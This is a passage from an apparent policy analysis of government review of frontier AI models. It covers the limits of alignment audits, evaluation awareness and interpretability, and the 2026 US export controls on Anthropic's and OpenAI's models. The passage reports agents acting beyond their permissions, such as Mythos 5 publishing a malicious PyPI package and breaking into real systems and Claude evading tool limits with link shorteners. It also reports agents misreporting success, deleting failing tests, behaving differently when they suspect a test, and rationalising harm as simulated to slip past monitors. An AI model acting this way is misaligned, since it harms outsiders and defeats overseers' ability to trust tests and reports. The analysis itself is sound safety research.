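If precautions continue, the test adds only about 0.03, because the precautions have already removed much of the harm it could have prevented. If a pass ends the precautions, the loss is about six times that gain. So the review does net harm if people drop their precautions for more than one in six of the models that pass. This is the charge of security theater expressed in numbers, and it applies even though the test is informative enough for a reviewer acting on it to block 30 percent of misaligned models.

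People who understood the test would barely relax their precautions after a pass. Precautions prevent harm worth 0.24 per model on average before the review, and about 0.20 after a pass. Only someone whose precautions cost an amount between those two figures should give them up. But people who wrongly believed that the test caught 95 percent of misaligned models would put the risk after a pass at about 1.4 percent, instead of 16. They would value their precautions at less than a tenth of their true worth, and would reasonably drop them. If people read the test's error rates, publishing them alongside the verdict would therefore remove some of the danger.

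It would not remove all of it, because relaxing can be rational for the person who does it and still make the outcome worse. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models someone who receives advice from an AI system and can also investigate for herself, which takes effort. In one example, crude advice leaves her better off overall because it saves her effort, but the value of her decisions, not counting the effort saved, falls by about 17.6 percent. A company that stops monitoring an approved model saves money. If most of the harm would fall on other people, the company may gain even though society as a whole loses.

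Cancer screening offers some evidence of how people react to passing an imperfect test. In *The contribution of a negative colorectal screening test result to symptom appraisal*, patients diagnosed with bowel cancer after a negative screening result recalled treating that result as "an all clear", although the leaflet had told them to watch for symptoms. *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a ‘false alarm’* cites a similar finding for breast cancer, where women partly blamed earlier reassurance for their delay in seeking help. But patients who know the test missed their cancer may exaggerate how much the result influenced them. Members of the public in *Understanding of a negative bowel screening result* thought a negative result might make people wait a little before seeing a doctor, but not that it would stop them from going if symptoms persisted.

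Research on road safety is also mixed. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers in safer cars take more risks, and that US safety standards therefore had no overall effect. According to *Give PrEP a chance*, later work proved his results wrong. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* describes studies in which cyclists rode faster in helmets and others in which they did not. None of this research concerns AI, but it makes partial relaxation seem more likely than total relaxation. In the example, partial relaxation is enough to cancel the test's benefit.

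### What the calculation leaves out

Delay reduces the benefit even of models that pass. Suppose a model is useful for six months before a better one replaces it, and review takes up the first month. With H = 3 and no precautions, following the test was worth 0.30. If the delay removes a sixth of the benefit but none of the harm, that falls to 0.18, slightly below the 0.20 from releasing every model immediately. If the harm also builds up month by month, the delay prevents a sixth of it too, and following the test is still worth 0.25.

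The calculation also treats a refusal as final. A developer can investigate a flagged model and either repair it or show that the flag was mistaken, so the 80 wrongly flagged aligned models need not be lost. Testers may also learn things from one model that improve the test for the next. Both make review more valuable than calculated here, provided the developer looks for the cause and does not just train the model to pass.

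Rival developers can make the test less valuable. If a reviewer refuses a model and a competitor without a reviewer releases an equally risky one to the same customers, the public's payoff at H = 6 would be close to the −0.40 that comes from releasing everything, rather than 0.

A government also has options between full release and refusal. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of release decisions, examines giving a model to defenders first, which leaves attackers one generation behind. For Anthropic's Mythos Preview, this was the best strategy at every cost the study considered. *Friend or Foe* (2025) proposes restricting an AI system's information and discretion, instead of testing it, to limit the damage if it doesn't want to help. Because real models don't divide neatly into aligned and misaligned, *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) asks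 when a system is aligned enough for a particular task, given its accuracy and how much it can affect.

Nobody knows p, and this is the hardest omission to repair. With H = 3, following the test is the best policy if p is between 10 and 30 percent. Below that range it is better to release everything, and above it to refuse everything. An official who could say only that p was between 5 and 50 percent could defend any of the three policies. She might not even be able to rely on Good's theorem, the principle that free evidence never hurts. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem does not extend to people whose probabilities are imprecise, at least under the existing theories of how such people should decide.

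## How well anyone can judge a model's alignment today

Nobody can measure the error rates assumed in the worked calculation, because nobody has a collection of frontier models whose alignment is already known. An expert reviewer in late 2026 would have to rely on less direct evidence, such as behavioural tests, audits by other AI models, the system's reasoning and internal activity, and records of real use.

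### Behavioural tests

In a behavioural test, such as the AI Security Institute's simulation of supply-chain attacks, the tester gives the model repeated chances to do something wrong and counts how often it does. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests. That claim is unreliable if the tests are poor.

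Good tests can also become less informative once they are well known. In 2025 Anthropic published scenarios in which leading models resorted to blackmail and corporate espionage, and it has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. Later models may be less inclined to coerce people, or they may have learned to behave well in a scenario widely discussed online. Testers need new scenarios to tell which. Anthropic's newer case studies are closer to ordinary office work. In them, agents altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript.

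### Audits by other models

People can write only so many test scenarios, so developers have AI models do much of the testing. With Anthropic's auditing tool, Petri, a researcher gives an auditor model a short instruction, such as to find out whether the target model will hide a mistake. The auditor plays the user, invents a company for the target to work in, and makes up the output of any software the target tries to use. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores the target's conduct. The researcher gets rates, such as the share of conversations in which the target deceived someone, and can check them against the transcripts.

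Such audits cover far more situations than human testers could, but people can check only a fraction of the transcripts. The auditor and judge models often come from the same company as the target, and models with similar training may overlook the same faults. Charnock and colleagues mention an Anthropic model nicknamed Hacker-Opus, which had learned to seek reward for its own sake. Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations did not detect severe misalignment in it, although it was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

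### What testing missed in Mythos 5

Claude Mythos 5 is the best-documented case of a released model that turned out worse than its audit suggested. Before release, Anthropic judged its behaviour roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's, slightly worse than Mythos Preview's and better than every other earlier Claude model's, but warned that it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals.

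In a cybersecurity exercise of the kind Anthropic regularly runs before a release, Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model tried to plant malicious code on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. It searched for an email account that PyPI would accept and for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, and eventually published its package. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them, which limited the damage.

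In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of this and three similar incidents, and acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not warned of misalignment this severe. The company had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was simulated and could not be solved within the permitted targets. It has since built such an exercise, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about 30 percent.

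The audit had therefore found the right kind of fault but underestimated it. It also ranked the models wrongly for this situation, since a model that had compared well with its predecessors did worst of those Anthropic tried in the new exercise. Another Anthropic experiment suggests that such rankings are fragile. Researchers replayed three of the incidents up to a harmful step and let various models choose what to do next. The table shows the share of replays in which each model did not take that step.

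| Incident | The model originally involved | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious package on PyPI | About 23% (Mythos 5) | 100% | About 85% |
| Break-in to outsiders' accounts | Near 0% (an internal research model) | Near 0% | About 75% |
| Attack on a real company with a name like the target's | About 17% (Opus 4.7) | Just under 50% | About 82% |

If a reviewer saw only one replay, their opinion of Opus 5 would depend on which one. It looks faultless in the PyPI replay, but in the break-in replay it looks no better than the model that did the damage. Anthropic cautions that these replays don't reliably show what the newer models would do on their own, because each covers a single step and begins with another model's actions.

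### Reading what a model writes

A reviewer who catches a model doing harm will also want to know why, because a mistake and indifference to harm need different remedies. The most obvious evidence is the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted that the model believed this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the model's statements had not justified such strong claims about its beliefs.

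Its researchers had tested those beliefs in the meantime. They showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of each step in the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion at only about 1 percent of steps. The researchers also replayed its decision to upload the package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead about 45 percent of the time with or without the added signs. When a line of output stated that the host was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, though in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated one.

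Opus 4.7 had a different fault. It identified its target as a real company, but acted on the assumption that the exercise's organisers had permission. In an unaltered replay, it still used the company's website 69 percent of the time. A banner saying access was not permitted cut this to 23 percent, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. Both models would have failed a test that recorded only whether they attacked a real system. But Opus 4.7 usually stopped when it was told it lacked permission, while Mythos 5 mostly continued until somebody removed all doubt.

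Experiments like these involve little more than editing a transcript and running the model again, so an outside reviewer with good access could do them. They are most useful after something has gone wrong, because the reviewer then knows which moment to replay.

Automated monitors can make the mistake Anthropic made in July. The company tested a new monitor that looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness in a model's reasoning, and found it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Based on the model's reasoning, the monitor classified the environment as simulated and the actions as therefore harmless. Monitors that detect dangerous actions and block them in real time did catch this behaviour reliably.

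Written reasoning is also becoming a poorer guide to a model's alignment, and not only in GPT-6 Astra. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### Reading what a model computes

The alternative is to look inside the model. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into English. The tool has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. One part writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The pair is trained to rebuild activations accurately,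 which is difficult unless the description preserves much of what the activation contained.

Anthropic used the tool in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. It revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers confirmed their findings by other methods. AI agents with the tool also did better than agents without it on a benchmark for investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

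However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, and the tool sometimes makes things up. It can also yield weak evidence. In the September assessment, Anthropic asked the internal research model whether it would continue if it were certain its target was real. 225 of 300 responses answered no, but in 210 of those the model continued anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated. The translations showed consistent signs of rationalisation in 10 of the 210, and no reliable sign in responses where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. This contrast is suggestive, but a reviewer could not base a verdict on a signal that appeared in about 5 percent of the relevant cases.

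Anthropic's interpretability team, which builds these tools, rates them similarly. For years the team mainly aimed to explain completely how neural networks work. Lindsey says this has proved difficult and that the team now focuses on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Translating activations into text has gone better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it, but the team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers announced a similar retreat from full explanation a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

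A government reviewer may also be unable to read a model's activations, because doing so requires access to the inside of the model, which developers seldom give outsiders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released versions of their tool for models that anyone can download, but a reviewer would need the developer's cooperation to use such a tool on the most capable models.

### When a model recognises a test

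All of this evidence is harder to interpret if the model detects that it is being tested. Researchers first measured this evaluation awareness by counting how often models mentioned being tested. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, in which such remarks rose from 2 percent to over 20 percent during one stage of training. The rates have since risen in some newer models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models did. But these counts miss any case in which a model detects a test without mentioning it.

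Anthropic's newer measure is meant to include those cases. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. These figures are estimates because they depend on tools like those the interpretability team considers imperfect.

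The company's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of whether recognising a test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. That estimate matters to anyone deciding how much weight to give a pass. Suppose the model behaves well in 1,000 audit conversations. In about 430 of them, its good behaviour may depend partly on its belief that somebody was checking. The reviewer could rely on the other 570, but they may not be a fair sample, because the scenarios with the strongest temptations are probably also the easiest to recognise as tests.

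In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models they examined made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real work. Most people who worry about evaluation awareness expect models to behave better in tests.

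A model's results seemed to depend more on what it thought the test was for than on whether it recognised a test. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions for correct and false descriptions. The gap between behaviour in tests and in real work was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong. For example, a model that thinks the tester is measuring persistence might push past a warning that it would obey in real work.

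If this holds more widely, a bad test result may reflect a misunderstanding, and a good one may show only that the model inferred what the tester wanted. This is also a problem for any official standard, because regulators normally publish how they test. A car maker who knows the speed of a crash test still has to build a car that protects the dummies. But a model that can identify an official test of whether it stays within its permissions might be careful about them only during the test. Keeping the scenarios secret would help, but it would make the reviewer's work harder for outsiders to check.

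In the Mythos 5 incident, a model made the opposite error and treated a real situation as a test. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 showed a related pattern in Anthropic's replication, where they took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. It was simulated, and the actions hurt nobody, so the 30 percent figure is hard to interpret. But a model that is more willing to act harmfully in simulations becomes dangerous when it mistakes a real environment for one. In its published principles, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A model that did so would be much easier to review, because recognising a test would not change its behaviour.

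### Watching real use

Records of real use avoid some of these problems, because the reviewer no longer has to guess how behaviour in a test will carry over. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) covers 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. The agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of sessions and seriously evaded the checks on their work in about the same share. In a less dramatic example, an agent converting a set of tests to a new format deleted one that it could not get to work, then announced that it had converted the set. The sessions came from a public dataset and from the agents of Transluce, the organisation where Zhang works, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

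Real use also reveals faults that testers had not thought to look for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on someone's server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and it used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web-browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) covers one case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the site marked it as spam.

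Anthropic says the known cases had minimal effect and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. Their mildness may help explain why nobody noticed them sooner. A month before, the company had reported that a search of about 481 million transcripts for incidents like the PyPI attack found nothing else as serious. A search for break-ins can easily miss an agent that shortens a link to get past a limit, and many tests would miss it too. If a tester scores an agent only on whether it obtained the data, getting around the restriction counts as success.

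Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations. That protects outsiders but makes the tests less like real work and perhaps easier for a model to recognise.

The main weakness of this kind of evidence is that it comes late. Philadelphia's police complained of a two-month delay before anyone detected and reported the false tip. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems in January 2026, and Anthropic found out in August, after its first search of 141,000 transcripts had missed the case. An agency with 30 days to review a model before release would have no public use to study, but it could ask for records of the developer's internal use, the source of some of the October cases.

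### What a clean record can show

Even if a model could not tell when it was being tested, a clean test record could not rule out frequent failures in use. If a model passes 1,000 tests randomly sampled from the situations it will meet in use, we can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about three times in 1,000. A model that performs a million tasks a day could fail nearly 3,000 times a day and still be consistent with that record. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million would require about three million tests without a failure.

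Testers can run millions of automated conversations, but they can't draw a random sample of future situations. People and models write the test scenarios, and they tend to write ones they can imagine. Mythos 5 met a combination of circumstances that Anthropic's tests didn't include, and running the same tests more times would not have produced it. The PyPI incident alone, however, was enough to show that Mythos 5 could be reckless.

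Testers mostly acknowledge this. As Alfour pointed out, the AI Security Institute does not aim to designate any system as safe. Anthropic considers it an open research problem to build alignment evaluations that give a representative picture of how a model behaves in use. A government that treated either organisation's results as a certificate of alignment would be claiming more than the testers themselves claim.

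### What outsiders could assess now

Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with employee-like access could still learn a good deal about alignment. They put more weight on examining how the developer trains the model than on examining the finished model, which outsiders can already do remotely.

Alignment is hard to judge partly because signs of misbehaviour can appear during training and then disappear. Charnock and colleagues cite Apollo Research's finding that signs of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goal while seeming to obey, may increase during training and later vanish from the model's written reasoning. The model may have stopped scheming, or it may have learned to describe its plans in innocent terms. Evaluators who see only the finished model might never know that the signs had appeared. Developers save versions of a model during training, and outsiders could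 test these as they would the finished model, without delaying its release.

Evaluators could also examine what the training rewards. Models learn partly by attempting tasks that software scores, and a model that can cheat the scorer learns to cheat. Evaluators could try to cheat a random sample of these tasks and check the developer's defences against cheating. Anthropic found that its monitoring reliably caught about 90 percent of the cheating methods the company already knew of. In a test that Anthropic considers unrealistically harsh, a model could see the monitor's reasoning and repeatedly rewrite its cheating, and about 40 percent of the methods fell below the threshold for a serious alarm. Anthropic also found that an error had made rewards depend partly on the model's private reasoning in 8 percent of training episodes, which could teach a model to make its reasoning look good.

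The hardest task that Charnock and colleagues propose is judging whether today's alignment methods will work on the next generation of models. Evaluators would test the methods and ask the developer's researchers whether they expect them to still work in three, six and twelve months. This would require a lot of computing power and people as skilled as the developer's own senior alignment researchers. Few such people work outside the companies, and those inside would be giving opinions about their own methods.

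A reviewer could use these checks to find out whether a developer is training its models in ways known to cause trouble. They would help in the same way that a hygiene inspection helps someone who can't test every meal. But careful training can still produce a misaligned model, since nobody knows all the causes of misalignment.

### Which parts of a standard exist

Researchers have done some useful work on each of the four parts of a legible standard, but much less on the threshold and the link to harm than on the other two.

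| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Clear definitions of particular acts, such as attacking a system outside the assigned task | Agreement on which acts, in which situations, make a model misaligned |
| Procedure | Repeatable scenarios, auditing tools and replay experiments | Scenarios that represent real use, and a way to correct for evaluation awareness |
| Threshold | Comparisons between models that took the same test | A pass mark |
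| Link to harm | Early comparisons between tests and real use | A way to predict harm from a score |

The procedures are further from a standard than they may appear in the table, because small details can change the result. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were off limits. The model stopped at once 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40 percent of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. Two competent laboratories could each write a reasonable version of this test and reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

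Thresholds have a similar problem. Anthropic relies heavily on AI models to grade transcripts, and says it trusts comparisons between conditions more than the absolute rates from any one grader. A grader that is slightly too strict will be too strict with every model, so the comparison may still hold. But a pass mark applies to the absolute rate, so the same error can change whether a model passes.

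A regulator could avoid setting a pass mark by requiring each new model to do at least as well as its predecessor on the same tests, with the same grader. This would be practical today, and the regulator would catch a developer whose models were clearly getting worse on those tests. But the regulator still wouldn't know whether the first model in the series had been good enough, and could approve another model like Mythos 5, whose worst behaviour appeared in a situation that nobody had included in the tests.

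## What US government review did to developers in 2026

In June 2026, US officials forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models and persuaded OpenAI to delay one of its own. The officials had no alignment test and had published no other standard for release. Defenders of review argue that officials can restrain developers even with poor tests. These events are only a rough trial of that argument, because they involve few models and the government has kept most of its rules and reasons secret.

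### An order about hacking ability

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, is mainly about cybersecurity. The text printed in the Federal Register calls for a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". It also tells agencies to design a voluntary framework for early access to models. Under this framework, the government would review a model for up to 30 days before it goes to "trusted partners" that officials help choose, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order does not mention alignment. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, including alignment with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

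An earlier draft of the executive order would have given the government 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. A White House spokeswoman defended the final version as a "common-sense approach" that balances innovation and security.

The Congressional Research Service warned that the review might miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, if officials defined the covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days were too short. The order's 30-day period is tied to a planned release, so a model that a company keeps for its own use might not be reviewed. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, wanted developers to disclose any sufficiently capable system, whatever its stage of development.

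Companies seemed free to refuse review, because the order disclaims any licensing power and Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a permit scheme with no plausible basis in statute. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used an export statute to stop two models.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5, the version for everyone, came with filters that block help with hacking, set so cautiously that they also blocked many harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours in total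 attacking these safeguards before the launch.

Sources disagree about whether the government had agreed to the launch. A person close to Anthropic, cited in the Miami Herald, said that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an unnamed official who told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to hold the models back. Each source had a motive for giving their version. Both accounts could be true if the officials who tested the model were not the ones who wanted to stop its release.

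At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to obtain an export licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, access to either model. Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed when it later sued to obtain the government's rules. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only on goods that pass through physical chokepoints, which software does not. In Transformer's view, officials knew that Americans would lose access too, and wanted that result.

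The action came after Amazon researchers reported finding a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the same exploit, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they did not already have. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, so Amazon or the government could repeat the test.

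Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave Congress the administration's account of the decision in July. According to S&P Global (2026), a congresswoman asked him about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report, but said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". Other departments had not reviewed the decision, and he said the law did not require them to.

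The official who spoke to Axios gave a more specific reason, saying that Fable 5 had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. This is a reasonable argument for a short delay, and it doesn't depend on alignment. Officials would only need to believe that people could use the model to hack and that important systems weren't ready.

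Anthropic and the department negotiated for two weeks. On June 26, Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in the talks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick had sent what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. He relied partly on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and partly on a regulation meant to keep American goods from military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the model's reported hacking ability gave the department a factual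 basis to worry about foreign military intelligence. But the law firm found no precedent for applying that regulation to all foreigners.

It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Fable 5 users receive answers but never see the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expects the department to reply that a foreign laboratory could ask enough questions to train a rival model on the answers. The essay finds this reply weak because the same regulations do not treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

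Members of Congress questioned the legal basis for the controls within a week (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn them. Anthropic complied and negotiated, which was probably the fastest way to get its models back, since a court case could easily have lasted longer than the 18 days of controls. The government can therefore restrain a developer for a few weeks even on doubtful legal authority, because waiting for a judge harms the developer more than complying does.

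### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on June 26 it released the model only to about 20 companies that the government had approved, as Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI attributes the limited release to a government request and says such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and from people who defend computer networks.

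The Center for AI Standards and Innovation then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who said on July 7 that the administration had given the company a green light, and OpenAI announced a public launch for July 9. A White House official objected to the phrase, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

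The June order does provide that, but it is hard to reconcile with what Kessler told Congress about a week later. He said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's voluntary path. A developer that heard both statements would be unwise to treat the next request as optional.

### The secret framework

On August 3 a White House official announced that the administration had finished the voluntary framework. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reports that the tests measure hacking ability and that the official did not say which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results. The next day officials went through the framework at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The framework is not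 classified, but the administration does not plan to publish it. An official reportedly said that its being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

What outsiders know comes mostly from leaks, which Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, collected:

- The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a source familiar with the briefing said it does not clearly define either condition.
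- It seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. That would exempt the Chinese models that worry Washington most.
- Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies review it.
- During the review the model stays in a high-security environment, and the developer's own employees have limited access to it.

Smaller companies fear that customers will prefer models that appear to have government approval. TMD's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reported that, judging by the leaks, the framework misses many core AI safety concerns.

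In August, Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of the participants, the terms they had accepted and the government's legal authority. It sued on September 1 after getting no documents. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the White House's cyber office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

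Protect Democracy asked for the review procedure, not for the benchmark or its thresholds, which are classified. There is a reasonable argument for keeping those secret. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes an AI entrepreneur, Siméon Campos, who expects developers to try to game any benchmark that regulators rely on. That argument doesn't apply to the procedure, because knowing who takes part or how appeals work wouldn't help a company train a model to pass.

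The nonprofit also points out that the secrecy hampers safety researchers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, researchers could not find out whether the government's review tests for that kind of failure. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders do not know whether the framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, developers could lose access to Britain's AI Security Institute, which has tested their models' inclinations as well as their abilities, and American reviewers would have no equivalent results.

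### Who did the reviewing

The June order assigns the classified benchmark to the director of the National Security Agency, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation did most of the publicly known technical work. Kessler referred to the center when a congresswoman asked who had assessed the risk from Anthropic's models. The center later tested GPT-5.6 and both the old and new safeguards for Fable 5.

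The center did this work in poor conditions. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation wrote in June that the administration had hired a new head for the center with experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic, then fired him within days. The remaining staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the period after Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April, and could not communicate with other agencies. Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the administration's AI strategy, said nobody he knew in the administration had worked at a frontier developer.

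If Ball and Kessler are both right, the office responsible for judging these models was forbidden to discuss them with the rest of the government for part of the crisis. The department has not published the assessment behind the June letter, so outsiders cannot tell how much the center contributed to it or whether the center's staff would have made the same decision.

### Whether the pressure restrained developers

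In one evening, the government stopped a model that, by Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people could use. According to the official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic had launched despite a request to wait. Two weeks after the shutdown, the government asked OpenAI to limit its launch, and OpenAI agreed. This sequence is consistent with Lutnick's letter having made official requests harder to refuse, which is how the Center for American Progress reads it. But there are only two cases, and OpenAI said it chose a phased release partly because benchmarks could not capture every way people might misuse such a capable model.

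While trying to get its models back, Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, engineers to work alongside government testers, computing power for joint research, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks. Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so the controls don't account for all of it.

A developer restrained by the government still needs to know what to do differently. Ball's main complaint was that nobody, including the government, knew what would satisfy the government. He wrongly predicted that officials would refuse every request for a general release until they had a safety standard. Within about two weeks, they had released Fable 5 and let GPT-5.6 go ahead, before the framework was finished. When he wrote, Ball was about to join OpenAI, which stood to gain from clearer rules. But events support the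 rest of his complaint, because the two releases did not show the next developer what it would have to prove.

Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no details of the security concern, whereas Frances Kelsey, the official who held back thalidomide, had told its maker what was missing from the application, such as longer toxicity studies. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before the launch, but that did not protect the company three days later. Developers might reasonably conclude that they should stay on good terms with officials and quickly fix whatever those officials raise. That is a form of restraint, but it directs effort at whatever worries officials that week. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both companies, told Axios it was "hard to build when there's a moving target".

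Unpublished standards also make it hard to rule out a political motive. Transformer called the decision to withdraw Fable 5 "entirely arbitrary" because it wasn't based on a formal test or agreed threshold. The administration had been fighting Anthropic since early in the year, when the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government put it on a national security blacklist. The Center for American Progress accepts that the June action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But it warns that a president could use secret rules to make one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other's.

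The delay to GPT-5.6 is some evidence that officials were not acting only out of spite toward Anthropic, because they also worried about a similar model from a company they were not fighting. But they sent OpenAI a request, while they gave Anthropic an order with a 90-minute deadline. The difference may have come from the companies' willingness to cooperate, the Amazon report or the feud. If the government had published its criteria, outsiders could have compared the two cases.

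There is too little public evidence to judge how government review affected developers after July. The administration has not disclosed how many models it has reviewed under the August framework, whether it delayed any of them, or what it asked developers to change. Developers may have improved their safeguards because they expected a review, or the reviews may have become a formality.

### What safety the delays bought

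| Model | What officials did | Length of the delay | Known change before wider release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Imposed export controls three days after launch | 19 days | A new filter against one jailbreak |
| Mythos 5 | Imposed the same controls, then exempted chosen American organisations | 14 days for those organisations | None in Anthropic's public account |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked OpenAI to start with about 20 approved companies | 13 days | More government testing, but no published change to the model |

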